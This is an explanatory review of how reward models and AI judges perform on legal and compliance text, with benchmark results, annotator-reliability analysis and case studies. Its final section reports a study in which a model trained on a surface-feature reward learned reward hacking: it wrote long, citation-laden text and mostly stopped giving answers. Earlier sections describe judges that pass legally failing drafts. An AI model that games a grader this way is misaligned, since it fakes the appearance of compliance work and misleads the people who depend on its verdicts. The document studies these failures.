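A preference label is only as reliable as the annotator's ability to tell which response is better. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) had lay people read advice on 18 problems in British traffic, planning and property law, half of it written by ChatGPT and half by lawyers. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Among the 50 who didn't know who had written it, ChatGPT's advice received an average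 rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new participants, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. When another group knew the source, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

In one of the problems, the council has refused permission for a coloured metal fence and told the owner to install a plain timber one. ChatGPT cited planning statutes and advised the owner to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its colour or material unless the property has special protection, for example in a conservation area. A reader who doesn't know planning law can't tell from the two answers that the lawyer has found a way to keep the original design.

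This study averaged ratings across all 18 problems and asked participants how confident they would be in acting on the advice, not how accurate it was, so it doesn't show that lay people prefer incorrect advice. Only three lawyers wrote the human answers, so their writing styles may also have affected the ratings. Even so, a reward model trained on such judgements would learn to favour whatever made ChatGPT's advice more convincing.

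In other specialist fields, AI judges agree more with lay people than with experts. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) reports that an AI judge agreed with lay users on 80% of comparisons in both dietetics and mental health, and significantly less often with experts. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with experts and lowered its agreement with lay users to 76%. A company that checks a legal grader against the opinions of non-lawyers could therefore overestimate how often the grader agrees with lawyers.

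False citations are even harder to recognise, because an invented case can look exactly like a real one. Schneiders and colleagues cite *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit in which a lawyer relied on cases that a language model had invented. Such incidents show that even professionals can miss false citations, but they don't measure how often annotators would miss them.

The detection rate matters because undetected errors can reverse the labels. Suppose annotators always reject a response when they notice a false citation, but prefer it 60% of the time when they don't, because the citation makes it seem better supported. If they notice fewer than one false citation in six, most of their labels will favour the response with the false citation. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would then reinforce this error in the reward model.

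Developers can respond by hiring lawyers and giving them the means to check each answer. For *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had legally trained annotators write criteria for each question from a reference answer, then had people check the preferred response against those criteria. This helps annotators find only the errors that the criteria cover. An annotator who checks the conclusion against a reference answer may still overlook a false citation in the reasoning.

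### One ranking fits all annotators

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between annotators as noise. In the version Rho and Lee describe, each annotator's judgement is a shared reward plus a random error. But lawyers can also disagree for consistent reasons. For example, a lawyer who advises banks may prefer a cautious clause, while one who advises start-ups may prefer a flexible one.

Reward scores don't distinguish firm disagreement among lawyers from shared uncertainty. If 60% of lawyers always prefer the cautious clause and 40% always prefer the flexible one, the best-fitting difference in scores is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The difference is the same if every lawyer is undecided and chooses the cautious clause 60% of the time.

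Some disagreements don't fit any set of scores. Suppose three lawyers rank three drafts as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No ordering matches all three majorities, so the Bradley–Terry model's best fit gives the drafts equal scores and predicts 50% for each pair.

Few studies have measured disagreement among lawyers. Annotators for LegalRewardBench agreed on roughly 80% of a small sample of pairs, but the sample excluded pairs without a clear difference in quality. Agreement on unfiltered legal work could be lower, as it was among the professionals in GDPval, who agreed about 71% of the time.

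Experts may also see no difference between two texts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, asked legal experts to compare human mediations with simulated ones in 20 disputes. The experts declared a tie on the legality of the mediator's solution in 95% of comparisons. The study tested how realistic the simulation was, so the ties don't measure disagreement among experts, but they do illustrate a problem with forced choices. An annotator who must choose between two equally lawful documents will choose on some other ground, such as style, and the reward model will learn from that choice.

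A reward model can represent disagreement if it predicts a range of opinions. WildReward estimates the probability that a user's satisfaction exceeds each level of a four-point scale, and computes its score as

1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3).

If half of lawyers would rate a document 1 and half would rate it 4, the probabilities that its rating is above 1, 2 and 3 are all 50%, and its score is 2.5. A document that half would rate 2 and half would rate 3 also scores 2.5, but its probabilities are 100%, 50% and 0%. A firm could use this difference to send the first document to a senior lawyer. Peng and colleagues developed the method for chat and did not test it on disagreement among experts.

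Disagreement between labelers needs to be preserved only when the legal question is unsettled. In that case, the disagreement is useful information about the law, and averaging it away makes the grader seem more certain than the legal profession is. If a statute or court has settled the question, a dissenting label is an error that a majority vote or a senior reviewer can correct.

### Large differences teach small ones

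Preference datasets mostly contain pairs of responses that differ in many ways, but whether a contract complies with the law can depend on one word. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a payroll provider to delete or return staff records when the contract ends, at the client's choice. A contract stating that the provider "shall" do so meets the requirement, but one stating that it "may" do so doesn't.

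*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if the rejected responses are obviously bad, a reward model may learn about format rather than subtle truthfulness. Legal datasets can have this problem too. To build training pairs, Huang and colleagues sampled six responses to each legal question and paired the best with the worst. For their benchmark, they required the preferred response to score at least 10% higher than the other. Selecting pairs with clear differences makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the near misses that lawyers look for.

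RM-Bench, a general benchmark, comes closer to testing small differences. It pairs correct responses with responses that contain subtle errors, and varies their style separately. In the easy setting the correct response is more elaborate, in the normal setting the styles match, and in the hard setting the incorrect response is more elaborate. The table shows accuracies that Peng and colleagues report.

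| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2% | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| WildReward-8B | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% |

The two models with the highest RewardBench scores have the lowest scores in the hard setting, and one of them scores below chance. Even when the styles match, all four models choose the wrong response at least a fifth of the time. The test questions are general rather than about contracts, and the errors in the wrong responses are not single-word edits.

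Franzone and colleagues tested Ministral-8B, an open language model, on questions about American housing statutes where the answer is a single word, "Yes" or "No". The model almost always scored "Yes" higher, whichever answer was correct. It was right on every question where "Yes" was correct and on 0.3% of those where "No" was. Training on preference pairs that reward the use of supplied passages partly corrected this, changing these figures to 60.7% and 74.2%.

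A grader's scoring method can also make small edits hard to detect. On LRB, a response's score was the average log-probability of its tokens, so that long responses would not be at a disadvantage. Suppose replacing "shall" with "may" in a 600-token contract lowers the log-probability of one token by 3 and leaves the others unchanged. The average falls by 0.005. That is enough to rank two otherwise identical contracts correctly, but a stylistic difference that raised the average by 0.01 would outweigh it.

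Scalar reward models may have a similar weakness, because they are relatively stable when a response is paraphrased. Replacing "shall" with "may" looks like a minor paraphrase, so these models could miss the change even when it reverses the legal verdict. Razin and colleagues did not test edits of this kind.

These problems are easier to fix than most, because a small change in wording can have a large legal effect. A lawyer who notices that "shall" has become "may" will have no doubt which version complies. Developers can therefore take compliant contracts, change one operative word in each and ask lawyers to confirm the effect. Each original and its altered version would form a reliably labeled pair for training a reward model directly on the distinction. A company could also use a separate set of pairs to test a grader before relying on it.

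### The criterion stays the same

A preference label has no date or jurisdiction unless the dataset's creators add them. Standards for a helpful chat answer change slowly, but the law can change in a day. Until 16 July 2020, a European company could rely on the EU–US Privacy Shield to send staff records to a certified payroll provider in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice struck the arrangement down that day, and a contract that relied on it lost its legal basis for the transfer even though its wording had not changed.

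Suppose the correct answer to a legal question changes, 70% of the preference pairs on it predate the change, and the prompts don't give the date. The prediction that minimises the loss gives the old answer a 70% chance of being preferred. The reward model will then rank every current pair on that question incorrectly, with some confidence, and adding more old data will increase that confidence.

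The same problem arises between countries, since a clause can be valid in one and void in another. LegalRewardBench covers mainly Chinese law, and LRB covers criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Good results on either don't show that a grader knows the law elsewhere. Neither benchmark compares accuracy before and after a change in the law.

A developer can make the criterion explicit by supplying the relevant law with each document. To test whether the ability to use supplied law carries over to another country, Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral-8B on general pairs and LRB pairs, then tested it on American law. On the housing questions, the average of its accuracies on "Yes" and "No" questions rose from 50.2% to 67.4%. On American bar exam questions, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, but each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the increase may be due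 to chance. Two Qwen models gained less than three points on either test.

The researchers suggest that checking an answer against a supplied text transfers more easily than jurisdiction-specific reasoning. The results fit this, since all three models gained more on the housing statutes than on the bar exam, although only Ministral-8B's gain was large. When the law is supplied, the verdict also depends on whoever selects it, because a grader given a repealed statute may apply it correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

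### What determinate answers can repair

A general reply to these objections is that many legal questions have determinate answers. Huang and colleagues argue that legal questions have more definite reference answers than open-ended chat does, because statutes and precedents supply them. If a developer builds each preference pair from a correct and an incorrect answer, the label records which answer is correct, even though it is formatted as a preference. The table shows how far this helps with each assumption.

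| Assumption | Do such pairs repair it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are comparable across documents | No | The loss still leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt |
| Merits can offset defects | Partly | A wrong answer always loses its pair, but the model may still learn to trade correctness against style |
| Annotators can recognise quality | Mostly | The label no longer depends on a reader's impression, except for errors that the reference answer doesn't cover |
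| One ranking fits all annotators | For settled questions | Open questions have no determinate answer to build pairs from |
| Large differences teach small ones | No | The incorrect answers must also be near misses |
| The criterion stays the same | No | An answer is determinate only for a given jurisdiction and date |

Developers could fix the problem with the first assumption by using determinate answers to label each document as a pass or a fail, instead of forming pairs. σ(r) would then represent the model's estimated probability of a pass. In the example with two contracts, the non-compliant version of A scores 1.9, which implies an 87% chance of a pass and, since its label is a fail, a loss of 2.04. Training would push that score down and push the compliant version of B up from −0.4. Adding a constant to both scores for a contract would now change the loss.

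Huang and colleagues tested the reply directly by training graders on about 39,000 pairs of responses to legal questions that had reference answers. Most of the questions came from exams. GPT-5.2 chose the best and worst of the sampled responses by comparing them with the reference answer. The table gives the trained graders' accuracy on LegalRewardBench for two base models.

| Grader | Built on Qwen3-8B | Built on Qwen2.5-7B |
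|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI judge, no further training | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Scalar reward model trained on the pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned judge trained on the pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |

Training helped both graders built on the weaker base model. On the stronger one, the fine-tuned judge improved by about three points, but the scalar reward model was less accurate than the base model with only a prompt. It also scored below Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model from the same Qwen3 family trained on general preferences, which reached 78.1%. Labels based on correct answers were therefore not enough to produce a better scalar reward model. The wide gap between the best and worst responses may be one reason, but the experiment did not vary it. The large share of exam questions is a less likely cause, because the scalar reward model built on Qwen3-8B scored only 68.4% without the exam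 pairs, although it was then trained on just 6,000 pairs.

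## How reward models and AI judges perform on legal and compliance text

In tests on legal text, graders either choose the better of two responses or score a single document. Scoring a single document is closer to compliance work.

### The design of LegalRewardBench

LegalRewardBench tests how models choose between two answers to a legal question. Huang and colleagues took the questions from their own collection of legal tasks, an existing benchmark and Chinese legal exams, and required a reference answer for each. The questions cover 41 kinds of task, grouped into five levels.

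| Level | Example of a task | Pairs | Extra length of preferred responses, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recite an article of a statute | 306 | 3% |
| Understanding | Extract a timeline from a case file | 228 | 18% |
| Analysis | Identify the points in dispute | 377 | 48% |
| Decision | Predict a prison sentence | 296 | 88% |
| Writing | Draft an indictment | 124 | 14% |

About 30 language models, ranging from 3 billion to a trillion parameters, wrote the responses. Except on writing tasks, the models had to give their analysis before the final answer, so that annotators could see faulty reasoning behind a correct answer.

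A simple rule scored the responses for three of the tasks. For example, a predicted prison sentence starts at 100 points and loses one for each month it differs from the reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the responses to all other tasks, which supply 1,149 of the 1,331 pairs, against rubrics written by legally trained annotators. Five master's students in law then spent 560 hours checking pairs, and the researchers kept only those where the student preferred the response with the higher automatic score. LRB has no such check because its labels came only from AI judges.

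The students and the automatic scores agreed about 80% of the time, so this step probably removed around a fifth of the candidate pairs, and probably the harder ones. If a grader is right on 87% of the remaining pairs and half of the removed ones, its accuracy over the whole set is about 80%. On writing tasks, where the students could also read the automatic scorer's reasons, agreement was 90%, higher than at any other level, perhaps because some students followed the scorer.

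Here too, a grader could use length as a shortcut, since preferred responses are on average a third longer than rejected ones, and nearly twice as long on decision tasks.

### Results by level

Huang and colleagues tested 38 graders: 29 general models given only a prompt and nine fine-tuned models. They showed each AI judge every pair in both orders because judges can favour a response for its position. The table shows six of the graders.

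| Grader | Type | Overall | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompted AI judge | 86.85% | 92% | 81% | 87% | 88% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted AI judge | 83.66% | 93% | 79% | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Fine-tuned judge | 78.25% | 78% | 73% | 83% | 77% | 76% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward model | 78.14% | 77% | 71% | 84% | 80% | 73% |
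| LegalOne-8B | Prompted legal model | 74.68% | 84% | 66% | 80% | 74% | 55% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar reward model | 67.02% | 61% | 62% | 68% | 73% | 73% |

The writing figures have margins of error of seven to nine points because that level has only 124 pairs. Even the best grader chose the worse response in about one in eight pairs, although the benchmark leaves out close calls and pairs on which the student and the automatic score disagreed.

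Almost the whole gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 comes from decision tasks, because their differences on other tasks roughly cancel out. Nearly half of the decision pairs ask for a prison sentence, and the preferred response is the one closer to the reference sentence. A grader that doesn't see the reference has to predict it. GPT-5.5's 73% on decision tasks therefore partly reflects how well it predicts Chinese sentencing, and is weak evidence of whether it could check a contract.

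LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, beat the general model Qwen3-8B by seven points at grading legal knowledge, but trailed it by almost 16 points on legal writing, where LegalOne-8B scored close to chance. Length may be part of the problem, since the writing prompts are more than four times as long as the average prompt.

Huang and colleagues also report that models usually judge better when they reason before giving a verdict. Of the five models they tested with and without reasoning, four did better with it, but only by 0.6 to 1.7 points, and the fifth did 0.9 points worse. Differences of that size could be due to chance.

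To check for self-preference, the researchers compared how often each grader chose its own response with how often the label favoured it. Every grader they list chose its own response less often than the label favoured it, and they conclude that self-preference is not a major source of error. But ordinary mistakes can produce the same result, so a mild self-preference could go unnoticed. If the label favours a model's own response in 80% of pairs, a model that grades with 85% accuracy and no bias will choose its own response in only 71%. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none of the responses, so self-preference can't explain its lead.

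### Whether general models transfer better

Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are the most robust graders for legal text and that fine-tuned reward models transfer less reliably. Their ranking supports choosing a strong general model from the graders they tested. It is weaker evidence about the effect of fine-tuning, because the graders also differ in size. None of the nine fine-tuned graders has more than 8 billion parameters, while every general model that beat them has at least 30 billion or an undisclosed number.

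Comparing graders of the same family and size gives a different picture.

| Family and size | Prompted model | Fine-tuned graders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 75.69% | 78.25% (Nemotron BRRM), 78.14% (Skywork V2) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.36% | 70.85% (Skywork V2), 68.90% (RM-RB2), 67.02% (older Skywork) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 65.78% | 68.22% (RM-R1) |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 56.20% | 71.37% (Skywork V2) |

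Six of the seven fine-tuned graders beat the prompted model, and the seventh was a third of a point behind. Most of the leads are small. If two graders disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 2.4 points, so a lead of two to three points is barely distinguishable from chance on its own. But nearly all the differences favor the fine-tuned graders, and the smallest Skywork model's 15-point lead is far too large to be chance. Training on general preference data therefore seems to have helped these models grade legal text.

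Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did about as well as DeepSeek-V3.2 (77.84%), a general model with 671 billion parameters, and needs far less computation. In a long training run, the difference in computation may matter more than Claude Opus 4.7's nine-point lead. It is unknown whether a fine-tuned grader of Claude's size would beat Claude. The test leaves out newer frontier models, so current general models may have a larger lead.

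LegalRewardBench is entirely in Chinese, so it's hard to tell how much of any loss in accuracy comes from the legal content rather than the language. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B tops RewardBench 2, almost six points ahead of its Qwen3 counterpart, but is seven points behind it on LegalRewardBench. The prompted Qwen3 base model also leads the Llama one by eight points, so most of the reversal was probably present before reward training. Qwen3 may simply be better at Chinese, so the ranking might not be the same for English contracts.

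### What training on legal pairs changed

When Huang and colleagues trained their own graders, the effect of training depended on the base model and the method. The table adds a middle step to the earlier comparison, with graders trained on only the about 6,000 pairs from LegalDelta, a dataset for training legal models, and not on the 33,000 from exams.

| Training pairs | Scalar reward model on Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned judge on Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward model on Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned judge on Qwen2.5-7B |
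|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted base model) | 75.7% | 75.7% | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| 6,000 from LegalDelta | 68.4% | 76.2% | 73.0% | 63.8% |
| All 39,000 | 73.0% | 79.0% | 72.6% | 70.8% |

Two scalar reward models were trained on the same 6,000 pairs. One was seven points worse than the first prompted base model, and the other was seven points better than the second. The exam pairs then improved three of the four graders and made almost no difference to the fourth.

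When trained on all the pairs, the scalar reward model built on Qwen3-8B fell furthest behind the prompted model on analysis, scoring 72% compared with 80%. The fine-tuned judge gained most on understanding, rising from 69% to 76%. Writing out a comparison may help a judge use abilities the base model already has, while a scalar reward model has to learn from the pairs how to turn its internal state into a score.

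LegalDelta had improved other models' legal answers in earlier work, so Huang and colleagues doubt that poor questions explain the weak results. Another possible cause is that the responses in the training pairs came from only two models, while those in the benchmark came from about 30. A grader could learn to recognise the typical mistakes of the two models and miss those of the others. The experiment did not test this, but training on responses from more models would be a simple way to do so.

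### Whether accuracy predicts better answers

The researchers also checked whether graders that score higher on LegalRewardBench choose better legal answers. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 100 questions, half from LawBench and half from LexEval, both Chinese legal benchmarks. Ten graders each chose the best of the four. Ranking the graders by the quality of their choices gave nearly the same order as ranking them by LegalRewardBench score, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped and a rank correlation of 0.98.

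| Grader | LegalRewardBench | LawBench | LexEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 52.1 | 56.5 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 51.3 | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.1% | 49.2 | 55.5 | 52.4 |
| No selection | – | 48.2 | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 67.0% | 49.2 | 52.7 | 50.9 |

Selection with Claude Opus 4.5 raised the average by 3.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the newer Skywork model. The older Skywork model lowered it by 0.1 points compared with no selection. That difference is negligible, but it combines a gain of one point on LawBench with a loss of 1.2 on LexEval. A grader that is right on two-thirds of the benchmark's pairs may therefore give no benefit in practice.

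The check is only partly independent of LegalRewardBench, which takes 182 of its pairs from LawBench tasks. On LexEval alone, the rank correlation is 0.92. The order of graders with similar scores is also uncertain, because there are only 50 questions from each source and the top three graders are within 0.3 points of one another. The result does suggest that large differences on LegalRewardBench matter when choosing among a few answers. But choosing from four applies only mild optimisation pressure, so the check can't show which graders would remain reliable with hundreds of samples or in reinforcement learning.

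### Marks for a single document

A pairwise test can't reveal that a grader marks every document too high. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI judge's marks with official ones in an exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment from the facts of a case. To pass, they need at least 50 marks out of 100 and no fundamental legal errors.

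The language models GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik (a Polish model with 11 billion parameters) took the exam. The official committee marked their judgments. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments, with the official criteria and a correct legal analysis in its prompt. Each cell below shows the committee's mark, then GPT-4o's.

| Criterion (maximum mark) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
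| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Flow of the reasoning (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| **Total (100)** | **37 / 88** | **30 / 90** | **8 / 85** |

The committee failed all three judgments, but GPT-4o gave each a comfortable pass, although it did mark the structure of GPT-4.1's judgment lower than the committee did. Its largest error was on legal provisions, where the committee gave each judgment 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each 28. Claude had cited articles that don't exist, and Bielik had mostly repeated provisions already quoted in the exam paper. GPT-4o missed these failures even though it had the correct analysis for comparison.

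GPT-4o put two of the three pairs in the same order as the committee, a pairwise accuracy of 67%, even though every verdict it gave was wrong. Raising the pass mark would not solve the problem, because GPT-4o's totals span only five marks, compared with 29 for the committee's. A pass mark of 91 would fail all three judgments, but it might also fail a good one.

The judgments could mislead people too. Karp and colleagues report that even the committee at first found them legally convincing and saw the faults only on closer reading. The committee's marks are also open to question, because two of its comments, as the paper summarises them, contradict each other. They fault Claude for naming a one-member panel instead of three members, and GPT-4.1 for naming several members instead of one, although the facts of the case were the same.

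Three judgments are far too few to estimate how generous AI judges are in general. GPT-4o is also an old model, and it scored 74.61% on LegalRewardBench, 12 points below Claude Opus 4.7. But the errors were large enough to justify checking any AI judge's marks against lawyers' marks before using that judge to pass documents.

The same study got much better results with narrow questions than with one broad judgement. Before considering an appeal, the Chamber checks formal requirements, such as whether the appellant met the deadline and paid the right fee. Karp and colleagues used language models to extract each relevant fact from 101 cases, and ordinary code to calculate the deadline. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no facts and 98.1% on other facts, such as dates and amounts. However, only 4% of the appeals in the dataset (about four) were late, which is too few to usefully estimate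 how often the system would catch a late appeal.

### Agreement with legal experts

Other studies check an AI judge against experts on a sample and then use it for everything else. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AppellateGen*, had language models draft appeal judgments in Chinese cases from the first court's judgment and any new evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked each draft from 0 to 5 for its verdict, facts, use of law and reasoning. Four legal experts reviewed the drafts in 50 cases, which gave these rank correlations between their scores and the judge's:

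| Quality | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.770 |
| Reasoning | 0.710 |
| Use of law | 0.630 |
| Facts | 0.453 |

Agreement is highest on verdicts, which are the easiest part to mark. The judge's instructions refer to the real outcome and require a mark of 0 for any draft that reaches the opposite one, so much of this agreement may come from applying that rule. Marking the facts is harder because the judge has to notice whether a draft of several pages took account of the new evidence. With 50 cases, the correlation for facts could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.65.

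Agreement between the judge and the experts on whether the appeal should succeed had a kappa of 0.452, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Yang and colleagues call this substantial, but it is moderate by common guidelines for kappa. If half of the appeals succeed, as in the test set, this kappa means they agreed on about 73% of cases.

Rank correlations also can't detect the problem in the Polish exam, because adding 50 marks to every total wouldn't change them. DeepSeek's marks were at least not uniformly high, since the best system averaged 2.5 out of 5. For a pass mark, how close that average is to the experts' matters more than any of the four correlations.

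Expert ratings are not always a reliable standard for testing an AI judge. In *BRIEFME*, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) had o3-mini rate section headings in briefs to the United States Supreme Court on a scale of 1 to 5, using guidelines drawn from legal writing guides. The domain experts they recruited for comparison often disagreed with one another. Some gave generic or irrelevant reasons, and the researchers suspected them of using AI tools. One of the researchers, who had a relevant background, then reviewed the experts' and the model's ratings, and the team concluded that the model was more reliable.

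That conclusion rests largely on one person who was involved in the project. It also depends on how good these particular experts were, so it doesn't show that o3-mini is more reliable than careful lawyers. The judge rated lawyers' own headings at about 3.5 on average and GPT-4o's at 4.3. Woo and colleagues had chosen Supreme Court briefs because accomplished lawyers write them, yet 43% of the headings in the summarisation task scored 3 or lower. Those headings may be weak, or the judge may be biased towards the way language models write. Woo and colleagues removed the low-scoring headings from the final dataset, so if the judge is biased, the dataset now reflects that bias.

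### Checking documentation against regulations

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) comes closest to testing compliance grading. It describes a tool that checks an AI system's documentation against five sets of rules: the EU AI Act, the GDPR, California's privacy law, Colorado's AI law and a Canadian bill. The developer fills in a standard form with sections on topics such as intended uses, training data and human oversight. Claude Sonnet 4 then compares each section with each article of the rules and gives a violation score from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (critical violation), with a reason.

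Most of these comparisons would be pointless, such as checking a contact address against an article on risk assessment. A language model therefore rates the relevance of each type of section to each article in advance, from 0 to 5, and the tool normally skips combinations rated 0 or 1. This reduced 4,907 comparisons to 2,204. The tool also puts 10 to 15 comparisons in each request, because answers became shorter and less accurate when a request contained more. Checking one system against all five sets of rules took under two minutes and cost about three dollars.

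To validate PASTA's scores, three lawyers with six to ten years of practice rated 324 pairs of a form section and a legal article, drawn from three completed forms and 18 articles of the EU AI Act and the Californian law. The researchers compared PASTA's scores with the median of the lawyers' scores.

| Measure | Violation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the lawyers' median | 0.63 | 0.76 |
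| Average error, in points | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Scores within one point of the median | 94% | 87% |

The 94% and the small average error are weak evidence. Most of the combinations involved little or no violation, so a tool that always answered 0 could also do well on both measures. The rank correlation is better evidence, because a constant score would have no correlation with the lawyers' scores.

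PASTA also tended to score the more serious violations too low. This is risky in compliance work, because a violation that receives too low a score may never reach a lawyer, though Yang and colleagues describe it as conservative and a sign of caution. A company would need to know PASTA's detection rate for serious violations, which the measures in the table don't show.

The choice of test material may also inflate PASTA's measured detection rate. The researchers tested only the six sections of each form that PASTA itself had scored highest for violations. This gave them more violations to study, but any that PASTA missed in lower-scoring sections could not lower the rate. A fairer estimate would include a random sample of low-scoring sections and of the comparisons that the tool skipped.

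The lawyers agreed moderately with one another on violations, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect. Adding PASTA as a fourth rater raised it to 0.62, which the researchers take as a sign that the tool behaves like a stable additional rater. Whether the rise supports that conclusion depends on the version of the statistic. If it measures the reliability of a single rater, the rise suggests that PASTA agreed with the lawyers slightly better than they agreed with one another. If it measures the reliability of the panel's average, a fourth rater as good as the lawyers should have raised it to about 0.66, and PASTA fell short of that.

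## What models learn from graders that reward the appearance of compliance

A model trained against a grader that relies on surface features can learn to produce those features without the quality they usually indicate. Researchers have shown this for legal questions, using a formula that scores only surface features, and for general instructions, using a learned grader.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

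Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, a paper for a law workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, trained the open language model Qwen3-8B to maximise

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × words.

They expressed each quantity in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped it at three. The formula does not depend on whether the response contains an answer or whether that answer is right. They trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

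They then tested the model on 320 yes/no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. They prompted the model to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" and counted any response without that line as wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
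| Share of questions answered | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |

Overall accuracy is the product of the two rows above it:

- before training: 0.900 × 0.556 = 0.500
- after training: 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072

If only the share of answered questions had changed, overall accuracy would have been 0.061. The missing answers therefore account for the whole fall.

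The ten-point rise in accuracy on answered questions is weak evidence, because the trained model answered only 35 questions and got 23 right (95% confidence interval 49% to 79%). It also answered a different mix of questions from the untrained model, with 18 of the 35 coming from two tasks. Based on its results for each task, the untrained model would have scored about 59% on that mix, so the different mix explains roughly three of the ten points. On a smaller test of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54% to 20%, but the trained model answered only five. These results don't show whether training changed the model's legal reasoning.

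### Why the answers disappeared

Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is optimal under this kind of reward. Adding "Answer: Yes" to the end of a long response full of citations barely changes its score, because it adds only two words and leaves the citations and legal terms unchanged. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0. A model that never answers therefore does as well as one that answers at the same length, and better than one that sometimes answers briefly.

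The proof explains why the reward did not favour responses that contained an answer, but not why the answers disappeared. Non-answers are among the highest-scoring responses, but a long response that ends with an answer scores just as well. The formula penalises short responses equally, whether or not they contain an answer.

A length limit probably explains much of the failure to give answers. Sahoo and Shenk cut off every response at 256 tokens, in both training and testing, but the reward formula kept adding points for length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half. Since the answer had to come last, a response that reached the limit often lost it. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or just ran out of room. Testing the trained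 model with a higher limit would help show which.

In one example about a contract clause, the untrained model gave the correct two-word answer. The trained model restated the clause in 203 words and never answered the question. Its response contained no citations or legal terms, so it gained reward only from its length.

Sahoo and Shenk recommend putting the answer first, capping the reward for length below the limit, and penalising missing answers. The penalty could be small, because under the formula, cutting two words to make room for an answer lowers the reward by only about 0.01 points. They suggest a penalty of 0.5. For a bare correct answer to compete with a long essay, the reward for correctness would have to be much larger, at more than two points.

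The choice of measure also affects whether a developer would notice the problem. Sahoo and Shenk tracked a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The average over the 320 test questions works out to 0.10 before training and 0.03 after, a small change even though the model had almost stopped answering. A company that trains a model to write compliance reports should therefore track how many reports reach a verdict, separately from how many verdicts are right.

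### The 89.3% citation figure

In an earlier abstract on the conference website, Sahoo and Shenk reported that 89.3% of the trained model's citations were structurally implausible. The full paper doesn't support this. A program scored each response by the share of its citations that had a plausible form, and gave 0 to any response in which it found no citation. The average score over 84 responses was 0.107, and subtracting that from 1 gives the 89.3%. This average is consistent with 9 responses with plausible citations and 75 with none that the program could recognise.

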